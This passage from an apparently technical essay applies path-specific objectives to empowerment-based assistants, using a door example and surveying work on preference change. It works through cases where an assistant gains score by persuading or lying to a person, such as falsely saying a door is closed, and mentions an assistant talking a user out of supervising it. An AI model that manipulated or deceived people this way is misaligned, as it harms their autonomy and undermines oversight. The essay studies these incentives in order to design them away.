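$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{x,Z_{x^*}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}].$$

The natural direct effect and the controlled direct effect can differ. Pearl considers a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because this patient takes no aspirin when untreated. Its controlled direct effect is positive if the researcher fixes the aspirin at a dose above zero.

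For an assistant, the controlled version would require the designer to choose a fixed set of preferences for the person. The natural version uses the preferences the person would have had anyway, so nobody has to decide what the person should want.

Everitt and colleagues note that the instrumental control incentive corresponds to Pearl's natural indirect effect, which is measured by holding the action fixed and changing only the intermediate variable. If an assistant has this incentive over someone's preferences, the indirect effect through those preferences is not zero, so the remedy is to stop rewarding that effect.

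With several intermediate variables, holding one of them fixed may not isolate the desired path. Suppose that $X$ affects $Z$ and $W$, that $Z$ affects $W$ and $Y$, and that $W$ affects $Y$. To measure only the effect that runs from $X$ to $Z$ to $W$ to $Y$, we can't freeze $Z$ or $W$, since both have to change. Pearl's solution is to change what each equation receives:

$$z=f_Z(x,u_Z),\qquad w=f_W(z,x^*,u_W),\qquad y=f_Y(z^*,w,u_Y).$$

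Here the $u$ terms are background variables, and $z^*$ is the value $Z$ would have had under $x^*$. $W$ receives the new value of $Z$, while $Y$ receives the old one. No experiment can arrange this directly, because $Z$ would need to have two values at once.

The general definition works the same way. We choose which arrows should carry the effect. For every other arrow, the variable at the head receives the value that the variable at the tail would have had under the reference action. The path-specific effect is the total effect of the action in this modified model.

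Pearl was motivated by practical questions, such as what a firm's decision would achieve if a competitor never heard about it. The answer is the decision's effect without the part that runs through the competitor's reaction. An assistant's designer wants the same kind of number, but uses it to score the assistant, so it also affects how the assistant behaves.

### The objective and its proof

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn path-specific effects into an objective for agents that act over many steps. They divide the state of the world at step $t$ into a robust state $S_t$, which the agent may use as a means, and a delicate state $Z_t$, which it may not. A state is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for it and easy to harm it by deliberately acting on it. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs.

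In their diagram, the agent's action $A_t$ can affect both $S_{t+1}$ and $Z_{t+1}$. Each part of the state also affects both parts at the next step, and both parts can affect the reward. The objective removes two sets of arrows, from the current step onwards:

- from the action to the next delicate state
- from the robust state to the next delicate state

If the designer removed only the arrows from the action to the delicate state, the agent could still influence that state indirectly. An assistant that gets no credit for talking someone into liking the right-hand door could put up a persuasive poster instead. The poster is part of the environment, so its influence on the person runs from the robust state to the delicate state.

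The arrows leaving the delicate state remain, so a person's preferences still affect what they do, what happens to their surroundings and how much reward the agent gets. The agent can take these effects into account when it plans, but it can't gain by changing the preferences.

The objective needs a default action $\bar a$ for comparison, and a policy $\pi$ that stands for what the agent will do at later steps. Filling in the later actions leaves a single decision to evaluate, so the path test applies. Proposition 1 of the paper shows that the objective for a candidate action $a$ is then, apart from a constant,

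$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}(\varepsilon).$$

This is the utility the agent would get from $a$ if the delicate state developed as it would have under $\bar a$. Here $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ is the whole future course of the delicate state, and $\varepsilon$ is the background variables. The constant is the expected utility of the default action, which is the same for every candidate action and so doesn't change their ranking.

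In the first part of the proof, the cuts leave no directed path from the action to the delicate state, so by the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, the modified diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on that state. The second part derives the formula from Pearl's definition. Because the cut arrows carry only default values, the delicate state always follows its default course, while the action affects everything else as usual.

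The incentive disappears only if the imputed delicate state is independent of the action under evaluation and of everything that action affects. If a designer estimates the person's default preferences from a survey that the assistant can influence, the path from the decision to the preferences reappears through the survey. If the designer instead lets the delicate state follow its real course, the formula becomes the ordinary objective.

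The framework includes Taylor's rule as a special case that has no robust state and mostly concerns one-step decisions. The two also differ in an example from a commenter on Taylor's post, in which an AI sees a coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Somebody will press a button if the coin came up heads. Paperclips are worth $\alpha$ if the button is pressed, staples are worth $\beta$ if it isn't, and anything else is worth 0. The sensible plan is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails. But if $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, Taylor's rule favours paperclips every time, because the button press in its formula comes from a separate draw, independent of the coin the AI saw.

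Pearl's construction uses the same background variables in the real and default scenarios. If a coin lands heads in one, it lands heads in the other, and an AI that conditions on what it saw follows the sensible plan. An assistant can therefore still use evidence about the person. If someone changes their mind overnight after talking to a friend, the assistant plans the next morning based on what they now want.

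### Writing option value in terms of the two states

Farquhar and colleagues wrote their objective for rewards, which depend only on which states and actions occur, but empowerment is a property of a distribution. This is a problem in a structural causal model, where fixing the background variables determines everything, including which door the person picks. With no uncertainty left, the mutual information between the person's action and the outcome is zero.

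Option value must therefore become a function of the robust and delicate states before it can serve as a utility. The construction below joins the two lines of work, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have trained an empowerment-based assistant on such an objective. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* optimizes the total effect, including any part that runs through the person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) also uses effective empowerment as its measure, and studies what happens to bystanders when an assistant serves one user.

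Salge and colleagues treat empowerment as a property of a causal channel, which gives the probability of each outcome when an agent is made to take a given action. This suggests a natural division. The surroundings $s$ supply the channel, while the person's inner state $z$ supplies the probabilities of their actions. Skill is an exception because it affects the channel too. Effective empowerment then becomes

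$$F(s,z)=I(A^H;S^+\mid s,z),$$

where the person chooses action $A^H$ by a rule $\pi_H(a^H\mid s,z)$ and $S^+$ is a later state of their surroundings. $S^+$ should leave out the person's own later inner state. Otherwise an assistant could score by giving people more ways to change their own minds.

The assistant can then score a candidate action as follows.

1. Simulate the default action and record how the person's inner state develops. Call this record $\bar z_{t+1}, \bar z_{t+2}$ and so on.
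2. Start again from the same point with the same background variables, and simulate the candidate action. The surroundings respond normally, and the person chooses by their usual rule, but the rule receives the recorded inner state.
3. At each step, compute $F$ from the surroundings in the second simulation and the inner state in the first. Predictions of outcomes several steps ahead use the recorded inner state at every step in between.
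4. Add up the results with discounting, and average over many draws of the background variables.

In symbols, the score is

$$J(a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 1}\gamma^{k-1}F\big(S_{t+k},\,\bar z_{t+k}\big)\Big],$$

where $S_{t+k}$ is the state of the surroundings in the second simulation.

The order of averaging in the last step matters. Suppose the designer doesn't know whether the person's preferences will develop by default to favour Left or Right by eight to one, and both are equally likely. In either case, the person's effective empowerment with two open doors is 0.503 bits, so the average is also 0.503 bits. If the designer instead averages the two predictions of behaviour first, each door gets a probability of one half and the result is 1 bit. The extra half bit comes from the designer's uncertainty about the person, not from any extra control the person has.

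A more serious trap comes from the way that learning systems estimate mutual information. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, mutual information is the average of

$$\log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a^H)}{P(s^+\mid s)}$$

over the actions and outcomes that occur. A designer might freeze the probabilities inside the logarithm at their default values and consider the job done. With the two doors, each Left choice would then earn $\log_2\tfrac98\approx0.170$ bits and each Right choice $\log_2 9\approx3.170$. If the assistant persuades the person to choose evenly, the average is 1.670 bits, which is more than the 1 bit that persuasion earned under the ordinary objective. The partial fix pays the assistant for making the person act out of character. To remove the incentive, the designer must also draw the person's actions from the default rule, as the second simulation does.

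Goal-based power needs the same treatment, applied to the person's behaviour rule. The rule that Heitzig and Potham take as given doesn't depend directly on the robot's policy, but the robot can still influence the person because the rule takes the state of the world as an input, and the robot's past actions affect that state. The designer has to separate the person's inner state $z$ from the rest of the state $s$ and write the rule as $\pi_h(s,z,g)$. Each capability $C_h^g$ then comes from the same recursion as before, with the person acting on $\bar z$ at every future step.

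### The doors again

In the three-door example, the robust state is the set of open doors and the delicate state is the person's weights of 8, 1 and 1. If the default action is to do nothing, the weights stay as they are. Choosing a default is harder when people's preferences would have changed anyway.

| Assistant's action | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.503 | 0.503 |
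| Persuade the person to choose evenly | 1 | 0.503 |
| Open Third | 0.922 | 0.922 |
| Open Third and persuade | 1.585 | 0.922 |

Persuasion alone now scores the same as doing nothing. The person might actually become indifferent between the doors, but the score is still calculated using their original eight-to-one preference for Left. Opening Third keeps its full value because it works by changing which doors are open, so an assistant that has to choose between persuasion and opening Third opens Third.

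The last row shows that the objective removes more than the gain from persuasion alone. Doing both raises the ordinary score by 1.082 bits over doing nothing. Opening Third alone adds 0.419 bits and persuasion alone adds 0.497. The remaining 0.166 bits arise only from the combination, because a third door adds more uncertainty when the person has no favourite. Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total when variables interact like this. The path-specific score includes only the 0.419 bits, so the assistant gets no credit for the interaction.

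The same method works for goal-based power. In the half-habit version, weakening the habit scores 0.632 bits, more than the 0.501 for opening the third door. If the designer treats the habit as delicate, weakening it scores 0.264, the same as doing nothing, so the robot opens the door.

In the two-step version with rooms behind the doors, holding the weights at their default values lowers persuasion's score from 3 bits to 1.222, the same as doing nothing. Locking Left still scores 2, more than opening Third, so it becomes the assistant's best action. A path-specific objective can therefore turn an assistant that manipulates someone into one that restricts them. The designer would need a different measure of option value, or a separate rule, to prevent that.

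### Holding the choice rule fixed

The calculation holds the person's weights at their default values but lets their behaviour change. With Third shut, the person goes Left eight times out of nine and Right otherwise. If the designer kept that behaviour fixed after the assistant opened Third, the person would never use the new door. Effective empowerment would stay at 0.503 bits, so the assistant would gain nothing by opening it.

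In the diagram, behaviour lies on the path that the objective is supposed to credit. The decision changes the doors, the doors change what the person does, and their actions lead to outcomes. Freezing behaviour would cut this path as well as the one through the weights. Freezing the rule cuts only the path through the weights, so the person still responds to new options, but with unchanged weights, and chooses Third one time in ten.

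Fixed behaviour also stops making sense when an option disappears. If the assistant locks Left, a person with fixed behaviour still walks to it eight times out of nine. A choice rule specifies what the person does for every set of available doors, and here the person goes Right.

The 0.922 bits depend on the weight of 1 on Third, which describes how the person would treat a door that has never been open. An assistant that has only watched them choose between Left and Right can't learn this weight from the data. If the true weight were close to zero, opening Third would add almost nothing.

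An assistant can also steer people in some ways when the choice rule is fixed. Real choices often depend on which other options are available, so adding an unattractive door near Right might make Right look better. A realistic choice rule would include this tendency. The assistant could then add the door to even out the person's choices, and it would get credit because the rule itself never changed. Whether such an effect belongs to the environment or to the person depends on where the designer draws the line between them.

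The cut from the robust state to the delicate state also excludes some benefits from the path-specific score. If an assistant unlocks a library, the score includes the person's new ability to walk in and take a book, but not anything they learn from reading it. This is because the calculation assumes their knowledge develops as if the library had stayed locked.

### What the assistant no longer intends

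Farquhar and colleagues describe their agent as one that doesn't intend to affect the delicate state. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention precisely in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. In the simplest version of their definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided it were also guaranteed to cause that outcome.

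They illustrate the definition with Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If Bob were guaranteed the insurance money without a fire, he would have no reason to start one, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were guaranteed to burn anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

Whether the assistant in the doors example passes the same test depends on its objective. Under the ordinary objective, when it can take only one action, it persuades the person to become indifferent and scores 1 bit. If the person were certain to become indifferent anyway, doing nothing would also score 1 bit. The assistant would then have no reason to persuade them, so it intended the change and fails the test.

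Suppose an assistant with the path-specific objective opens Third and also persuades the person, scoring 0.922. If the person were certain to become indifferent anyway, doing nothing would still score only 0.503. If Third were certain to open anyway, doing nothing would score 0.922. So the assistant intended to open the door but not to change the person, even though it did both.

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. An instrumental control incentive requires the same kind of path, so cutting the arrows that complete every such path rules out both the intention and the incentive.

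The objective still allows the assistant to influence what the person wants. Opening Third scores 0.922 bits with or without persuasion, so the assistant is indifferent between the two. Even a tiny penalty for talking would make it stay silent. But if talking helped it open the door, perhaps because it had to ask where the key was, it would talk and ignore any effect of the conversation on what the person wants. The method therefore relies on stability, meaning that influence nobody aims at is unlikely to do harm.

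An objective that penalizes the assistant whenever the person's weights change makes the utility depend directly on the weights, which creates a new path from the decision through the weights to the score. The assistant then gains by keeping the weights constant, so it might turn away a friend who would have changed the person's mind. Under the path-specific objective, it has no reason to interfere with the friend's influence on the person's preferences.

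Heitzig and Potham's proposed penalty on false beliefs about other people has the same structure. They intend it to give the robot a reason to share its model of human behaviour with the people around it, so the penalty deliberately creates an incentive to change their beliefs towards what the robot takes to be true. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further and has the system govern how a person's values and beliefs change, within set tolerances and relative to a baseline policy. It argues that empowerment "cannot be evaluated solely over external states", and that a system should avoid narrowing a person's ability to revise their views. A path-specific objective gives no credit for preserving that ability, but it has the advantage that the designer doesn't need to specify which changes in a person are good.

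The result about intention also assumes that the assistant maximizes the objective, but trained systems sometimes learn something else. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still carried on to the end of the level. Getting the coin made no difference to what the agent did, so by Ward and colleagues' definition it had not intended to get the coin, even though it had been rewarded for doing so in training.

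A designer could test an assistant without knowing its goals. The designer would fix the person's preferences so that talking can't change them, then check whether the assistant still talks to the person in the same way. If its behaviour changes, it was probably talking in order to change those preferences.

The test can mislead when the intervention changes more than the outcome. Ward and colleagues report that GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably made the request look dangerous, but someone applying the test naively would conclude that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. With a simulated person, the designer can avoid this problem by fixing the preferences directly without telling the assistant.

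## Deciding which changes in a person count as influence and which as help

A path-specific objective protects only what its designer puts in the delicate state. It is easy to decide to include a person's preference for one door over another, because few people want an assistant that gains by talking them out of their tastes. It is harder to decide whether to include knowledge and skill, because teaching someone changes their inner state just as persuading them does, but is also one of the main ways people give each other more options.

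### What makes a state delicate

Farquhar and colleagues call a state delicate if it is both subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (easy to harm deliberately). The designer can directly reward good values of a state that isn't subtle, and a state that isn't manipulable needs little protection. Stability, meaning whether the state also withstands unintended influence, is a separate question.

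They give five reasons why a state can be subtle:

- Its values have no acceptable ranking, or writing one down would be unethical. Political views are an example.
- A ranking exists, but nobody trusts the designers to describe it.
- The reward is unenforceable. If the state is the program that computes the reward, an agent that changes the program can also remove the penalty for doing so.
- Rewarding the state would be illegal. Deliberately influencing the price of an asset, for instance, may be market manipulation.
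- The designer leaves the state out to keep roles separate, much as a judge may have to apply the law while ignoring the political consequences.

All five reasons can apply to a person's mind. For example, if an assistant talks a user out of wanting to supervise it, the user no longer objects, so nothing can be enforced through the user's objection. On legality, *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites the then-draft EU AI Act's ban on subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause harm. The last reason applies when a company uses customers' ratings to compare assistants, because the ratings are informative only if the assistants don't influence the raters.

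The delicate state can include some parts of a person and exclude others. In a simulated recommender system, Farquhar and colleagues treat users' tastes as delicate but their loyalty, which determines how often they come back, as robust. They consider it wrong to try to shape tastes but fine to earn loyalty through good service. They also call the choice of what to protect a complicated ethical decision, which means that the designer can't derive it from the mathematics.

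### Sorting the parts of a person

The two conditions give a clear answer for some parts of a person and a mixed one for others.

| Part of the person | Hard to write a reward for? | Easy to harm deliberately? | What the assistant ignores if this part is delicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Yes | Yes | Persuasion, and help with acquiring a taste |
| Habits | Partly | Yes | Conditioning, and help with quitting smoking |
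| Beliefs | Facts less so, values yes | Yes | Lies, and information |
| Skills | Usually not | Less so | Teaching and practice |
| Health | Usually not | Yes | Treatment, rest and harm to the body |

Preferences are the clearest case for protection. Habits are less clear because people often know which ones they want to lose, and a designer could reward an assistant for helping with those. Skills and health mostly don't meet the first condition, since being able to do more, or being in less pain, is nearly always better. An assistant could help someone who has trouble walking by building a ramp or helping with physiotherapy, but if health were part of the delicate state, only the ramp would count toward the assistant's objective.

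Franklin and colleagues separate conative states, which concern how the world ought to be, from cognitive states, which concern how it is. Their definition of preference covers every process, conscious or automatic, that makes someone like or dislike something. The model of behaviour they build on classes habits as automatic motivation, so a designer who follows their account would protect habits along with preferences. Knowledge and skills belong to capability, which the designer could leave robust.

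But a person's skills and preferences affect each other. Franklin and colleagues note that people tend to prefer activities they find easy, and that doing something often comes before liking it. Suppose an assistant teaches someone the piano, treating skills as robust and preferences as delicate. The assistant gets credit for the pieces the person can now play but none for the person coming to love playing, even if they hoped for this when they started.

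Short-lived states such as hunger are also hard to classify. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) discusses whether someone who no longer wants breakfast after eating it has changed their preferences, and finds it debatable. If a designer counts hunger as a protected preference, an assistant planning breakfast would value a second helping as if the person had never eaten the first.

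### Telling someone about a door

Changes in a person's beliefs are the hardest to classify as influence or help. Suppose all three doors are open, but the person doesn't know about Third. They choose among the doors they believe to be open, with the usual weights of 8, 1 and 1, so they go Left eight times out of nine and Right otherwise. Effective empowerment is 0.503 bits.

If the assistant only tells the truth about Third, the person goes Left eight times out of ten and takes each of the other doors once, which scores 0.922 bits. If it also lies that Left is closed, the person chooses evenly between Right and Third, and the score rises to 1 bit. A worse lie raises the score further. If the assistant mentions Third but claims that somebody has mixed up the signs on the doors, the person picks one of the three at random, which scores 1.585 bits.

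If the designer treats beliefs as robust, the assistant gains more by lying than by telling the truth. If the designer treats beliefs as delicate, every message scores 0.503, the same as silence, so the assistant gains nothing by doing either.

Another drawback of protecting beliefs is that the assistant has no reason to do anything that the person would have to notice before using it. In the original example, Third was shut, and opening it raised the score to 0.922, assuming the person would notice the open door. If the objective holds their beliefs at the default, the simulated person still thinks Third is shut and never tries it, so opening the door scores 0.503 too.

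Changing which causal path the objective excludes doesn't solve the problem, because telling the person the truth and lying to them affect the score through the same path. In both cases, the assistant's decision affects the person's beliefs, which affect their choice, which affects option value. The two cases differ in whether the resulting belief is true, and the causal path doesn't show that.

A designer could try protecting the belief about Left and leaving the belief about Third unprotected. This works when Third is open, because the truth scores 0.922 and the lie about Left adds nothing. But if Third is shut and the assistant says it is open, the person walks up to it one time in ten and ends up in front of a shut door. If the measure counts that as a separate outcome, the lie about Third scores 0.922, while silence scores 0.503.

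The measure of option value also affects which lies pay. Take goal-based power with $\zeta = 2$, with each door's outcome as a possible goal, and suppose that the person always does what their beliefs suggest will achieve their goal. A person who has never heard of Third can't reach it when it is their goal, and a person who thinks Left is closed can't reach Left. With beliefs robust, the scores in bits are:

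| What the assistant says | Effective empowerment | Goal-based power |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.503 | 1 |
| Third is open | 0.922 | 1.585 |
| Third is open and Left is closed | 1 | 1 |
| Third is open and the signs are mixed up | 1.585 | −1.585 |

Goal-based power is higher here when you believe the truth, because a false belief about your own options keeps you from reaching a goal. That is an advantage over effective empowerment, which counts confusion as control. It may not protect against deception in general, though. Heitzig and Potham suggest, without formal analysis, that their robot might still mislead people about each other where correct beliefs would leave them less able to reach their goals.

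### Leaving knowledge open and requiring honesty

The simplest proposal is to protect preferences and leave knowledge robust. On its own, this fails in the door case, because the lie about Left earns 1 bit without changing the person's preferences. If the designer added a rule against false statements, the best remaining message would be the truth about Third.

Such a rule still lets the assistant choose which truths to tell. Suppose that Left leads to a café. The assistant could truthfully describe every drawback of the café and say nothing about the rooms behind Right and Third, until the person has no favourite. Whether this raises the assistant's score depends on how the designer classifies the weight of 8 on Left. If it is a preference, the score still uses the 8, and the assistant gains nothing by running down the café. If it reflects a belief about how good the café is, making the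 person undecided raises the score from 0.922 to 1.585 bits.

Real preferences usually depend partly on beliefs. *Constructive Alignment* reports earlier research by the same team in which students' preferences about their education rested on inaccurate folk theories and changed when those theories were corrected. An assistant that strictly protects preferences gets no credit for how such a correction changes a student's choices. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, acknowledge that researchers often use "preferences" to include beliefs and knowledge, and leave finer definitions to future work.

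### Comparing beliefs with the facts

Whether Left is open is a fact about the world, so an objective can compare the person's belief with it. Heitzig and Potham propose something similar, a penalty on the gap between people's beliefs and the robot's own model. As written, the penalty doesn't affect the door case, because it covers only beliefs about other people's behaviour.

Extending the penalty to doors would help. Suppose that the designer measures the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is 1 bit for each door about which the person is certain and wrong. Let the penalty be $\lambda$ times the total gap, and count ignorance of Third as certainty that there is no way through it. With beliefs robust, the scores are:

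- $0.503-\lambda$ for silence
- $0.922$ for the truth about Third
- $1-\lambda$ for the truth about Third with the lie about Left

Telling the truth scores higher than lying if $\lambda$ is above 0.078. A lie that raised option value by more would need a larger penalty, so the designer would have to know in advance the most that any lie could raise option value.

The penalty also depends on the assistant's model being accurate. If the model wrongly represents Left as closed, the assistant gains by telling people that Left is closed. Heitzig and Potham raise the related worry that faults in training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, particularly of human behaviour. An assistant with such a model would give people wrong information while its measured gap shrank.

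*Constructive Alignment* uses a limit instead of a penalty. Under its rule of epistemic integrity, the expected factual error in a person's beliefs must not grow from one step to the next. The rule covers beliefs that influence preferences, and it gives the right answer if we apply it to beliefs about the doors. It allows telling the person about Third, which reduces one error and creates none, but forbids adding the lie about Left, because that creates a new error.

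This works because the rule applies to each belief separately. A rule on total error would allow the lie about Left, because the assistant also corrects the person's mistaken belief about Third, so the person still has one mistaken belief in total.

Because the rule depends on what the person ends up believing, it also catches true statements that mislead. It doesn't catch the one-sided account of the café if every statement in it brings a belief closer to the truth. It also needs an agreed standard of evidence, and *Constructive Alignment* advises caution where reliable evidence is scarce. The rule applies only to factual error, not to moral disagreement.

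Carroll and colleagues also mention the option of evaluating everything as the person would if their beliefs were correct. With an ordinary reward, this distinguishes the truth from the lie, because a person who knew all the facts would object to being kept away from Left. It doesn't distinguish them with effective empowerment, where the score depends on how the person chooses. A simulated person whose beliefs are always correct chooses among all three doors whatever the assistant says, so silence, truth and lie all score 0.922.

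Correct beliefs fix the problem with opening a door. If Third starts shut, opening it now raises the score from 0.503 to 0.922, because the simulated person knows it is open. But the assistant could get the same increase without telling the real person that Third is open. Channel capacity has the same defect, which is why Cannell's assistant had no reason to tell anyone the password.

### Asking people what they want to want

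Ashton and Franklin object to the path-specific approach by name. They argue that some users welcome the way a recommender system changes their tastes, and that causal analysis alone is not enough to distinguish these changes from unwelcome ones.

Ashton and Franklin propose that the system learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, and someone else may dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves. Ashton and Franklin distinguish these attitudes from wishes about future preferences. A person with a guilty pleasure may have no wish to lose it, while one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out on a whole cuisine.

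People also care how a change comes about. Most are happy for their tastes to change through learning and experience but object when somebody changes them deliberately without permission. Franklin and colleagues call these attitudes preference-change preferences. Ashton and Franklin add that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, since people can be manipulated even when they know how it works.

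This gives a sensible answer in the door case, since nearly everyone would want to hear about Third and would object to the lie about Left. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system ask for consent before showing users something that would change them, much as film classifications warn viewers. An honest request for consent would defeat the lie, because the assistant would have to reveal that Left is open. But asking for consent to tell the truth is odd, because asking whether the person would like to hear about a third door already tells them that there is one.

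Meta-preferences help most with persuasion. One person might go Left out of habit but wish they liked Right more, while another is happy with Left. Under a strict cut, an assistant gets no credit for getting either person to like Right more. Meta-preferences distinguish the two people, which no fact about the doors could do.

Ashton and Franklin admit that a system could change someone's meta-preferences first and then change their preferences with their full approval. In the causal diagram, the meta-preferences become another variable on a path from the assistant's decision to its score, so there can be an instrumental control incentive on them. The designer would have to treat them as delicate and use the meta-preferences that the person would have had anyway. Using meta-preferences therefore doesn't remove the need for the causal cut, which has to be applied to them too.

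Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences are at least more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but it won't change their wish to be healthy. A chronic illness might. They leave open how easily a system could shift meta-preferences. Franklin and colleagues also warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

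### Standards for people who change

Someone asks an AI to help them eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food, then tells it to forget that and order some. Carroll and colleagues open with this case because the AI has to choose between two versions of the same person. They represent a person by a cognitive state $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and give each state its own reward function $R_\theta$. They then compare eight standards for deciding which reward function should count.

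| Standard | Who judges each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | The AI gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person as they end up | Earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Early preferences become locked in |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI gets no credit for improving on that course |
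| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, provided the AI has not altered their course | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | The version that the designer considers right | The designer has to choose that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version that the AI could bring about | One objection blocks an action |

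They list the work of Farquhar and colleagues under natural shifts. In symbols, that standard maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Each step counts according to what the person might have wanted by then if the AI had never acted. The match is close but not exact, because a path-specific objective pairs each simulated future with the default that follows from the same chance events, while this formula averages over all the defaults.

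Carroll and colleagues show that the natural-shifts standard can still produce harmful influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but never pursues it. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate the life once he lived it. If the AI does nothing, he keeps his ambition, so under this standard a poet's life is evaluated by the ambition he has without ever having tried it. The assistant therefore pushes him to become a poet, which makes him miserable.

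The same thing can happen with doors. Suppose opening Third lets the person look inside, and what they see puts them off Third completely. They go back to choosing Left eight times out of nine, so their effective empowerment is 0.503 bits. The path-specific score is still 0.922, because it uses the weight that Third would have had if they had never looked. The assistant isn't trying to change the person's preferences here, but its score is based on preferences they no longer have.

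Another pair of examples shows why no formula can separate influence from help. An AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. At first, he values exposure at −100 per step and being left alone at 10. Once he believes, he values exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps, constant exposure earns a total real-time reward of 100, while leaving him alone earns 30, so an AI that maximizes real-time reward makes him a conspiracy theorist.

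Diana is tired and lying on the couch, scrolling through bad news. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes when tired but wants once she has energy. Carroll and colleagues give her example the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a rule based only on the numbers has to treat them alike. The natural-shifts standard leaves both alone, which is right for Bob but perhaps wrong for Diana.

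Carroll and colleagues concede that the argument partly depends on how little the model contains, and that a fuller model might include whatever makes the two cases different. A designer can separate the truth about Third from the lie about Left by adding to the model whether each door is open. Separating Bob's case from Diana's requires deciding which version of each person should be listened to, and measuring the world can't settle that.

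Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is meant to avoid choosing between versions of a person. The AI may follow a policy only if every version of the person it could bring about would rate that policy at least as highly as inaction. Among these policies, it picks one that can't be made better for one version without being made worse for another. If each version of the person mainly wants to reach the doors they like, the AI may tell them about Third but may not tell the lie about Left, because any version that prefers Left would rate the lie below inaction.

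The drawback is that every version of the person has a veto, including versions that would exist only if an AI had created them. Tired Diana blocks the nudge, and Bob the believer would block some ways of keeping him away from conspiracy theories. *Constructive Alignment* objects that in real settings the standard would often recommend doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest that designers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

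### Guiding change openly

*Constructive Alignment* starts from the view that an AI system that interacts with people will always influence what they want, so designers should govern that influence openly. It holds that empowerment also depends on how people's beliefs and preferences develop, so it would count an assistant's effect on the person and set conditions on that effect.

Epistemic integrity is one of these conditions. Another, bounded influence, compares the preferences a person is likely to have under the AI's policy with those they would have under a baseline policy. It limits the difference at each step and the total over time. The baseline can vary with the setting. For a teaching system, it might be a human tutor's influence, which would leave room for a pupil to come to like mathematics.

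A limit of this kind reduces manipulation but, unlike a causal cut, leaves the assistant an incentive to manipulate up to the limit. Suppose that only Left and Right are open, and that the rule lets an assistant lower the person's chance of going Left by up to ten percentage points. An assistant that maximizes effective empowerment would use the whole allowance, lowering the chance from 0.889 to 0.789 and raising the score from 0.503 to 0.744 bits. That increase is almost half of what it could gain by making the person completely indifferent.

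A further condition requires that the person, looking back at the end, would endorse what happened. This would protect Derek, who would regret becoming a poet. It is weaker against an assistant that can shape the person's later judgment, because someone converted to a conspiracy theory may be glad of it. Carroll and colleagues make the same criticism of the final-reward standard. *Constructive Alignment* imposes its conditions together, so the limit on influence restricts how far the assistant could shape that judgment. It leaves to later research how large that limit should be, which baseline to use and how to measure endorsement.

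The assistant's social role could help fill in those blanks. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences change too much, and depend too much on context, to be the target for a general-purpose assistant. It proposes aligning the assistant with the ideal of a good assistant, under standards that everyone affected has helped to agree on. A good tutor may change what a pupil enjoys, while a good receptionist mentions the third door and doesn't lie about the first. People judge each other this way, but somebody still has to turn the standard into an objective or a rule that a machine can follow.

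### The case for the strict cut

All these alternatives give the assistant some reason to change the person, or at least let it gain by doing so. They are safe only if the designer gets the standard right, and an assistant that is good at maximizing its score will find where the standard is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to remove the incentive altogether, pointing out that otherwise someone has to write down which preferences people should have.

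The strict cut's failures are also easier to notice. If a designer protects too much, the assistant is less helpful, and users can see that it never volunteers anything. But people are badly placed to notice when an assistant has deceived them or changed what they want, which may happen if the designer protects too little.

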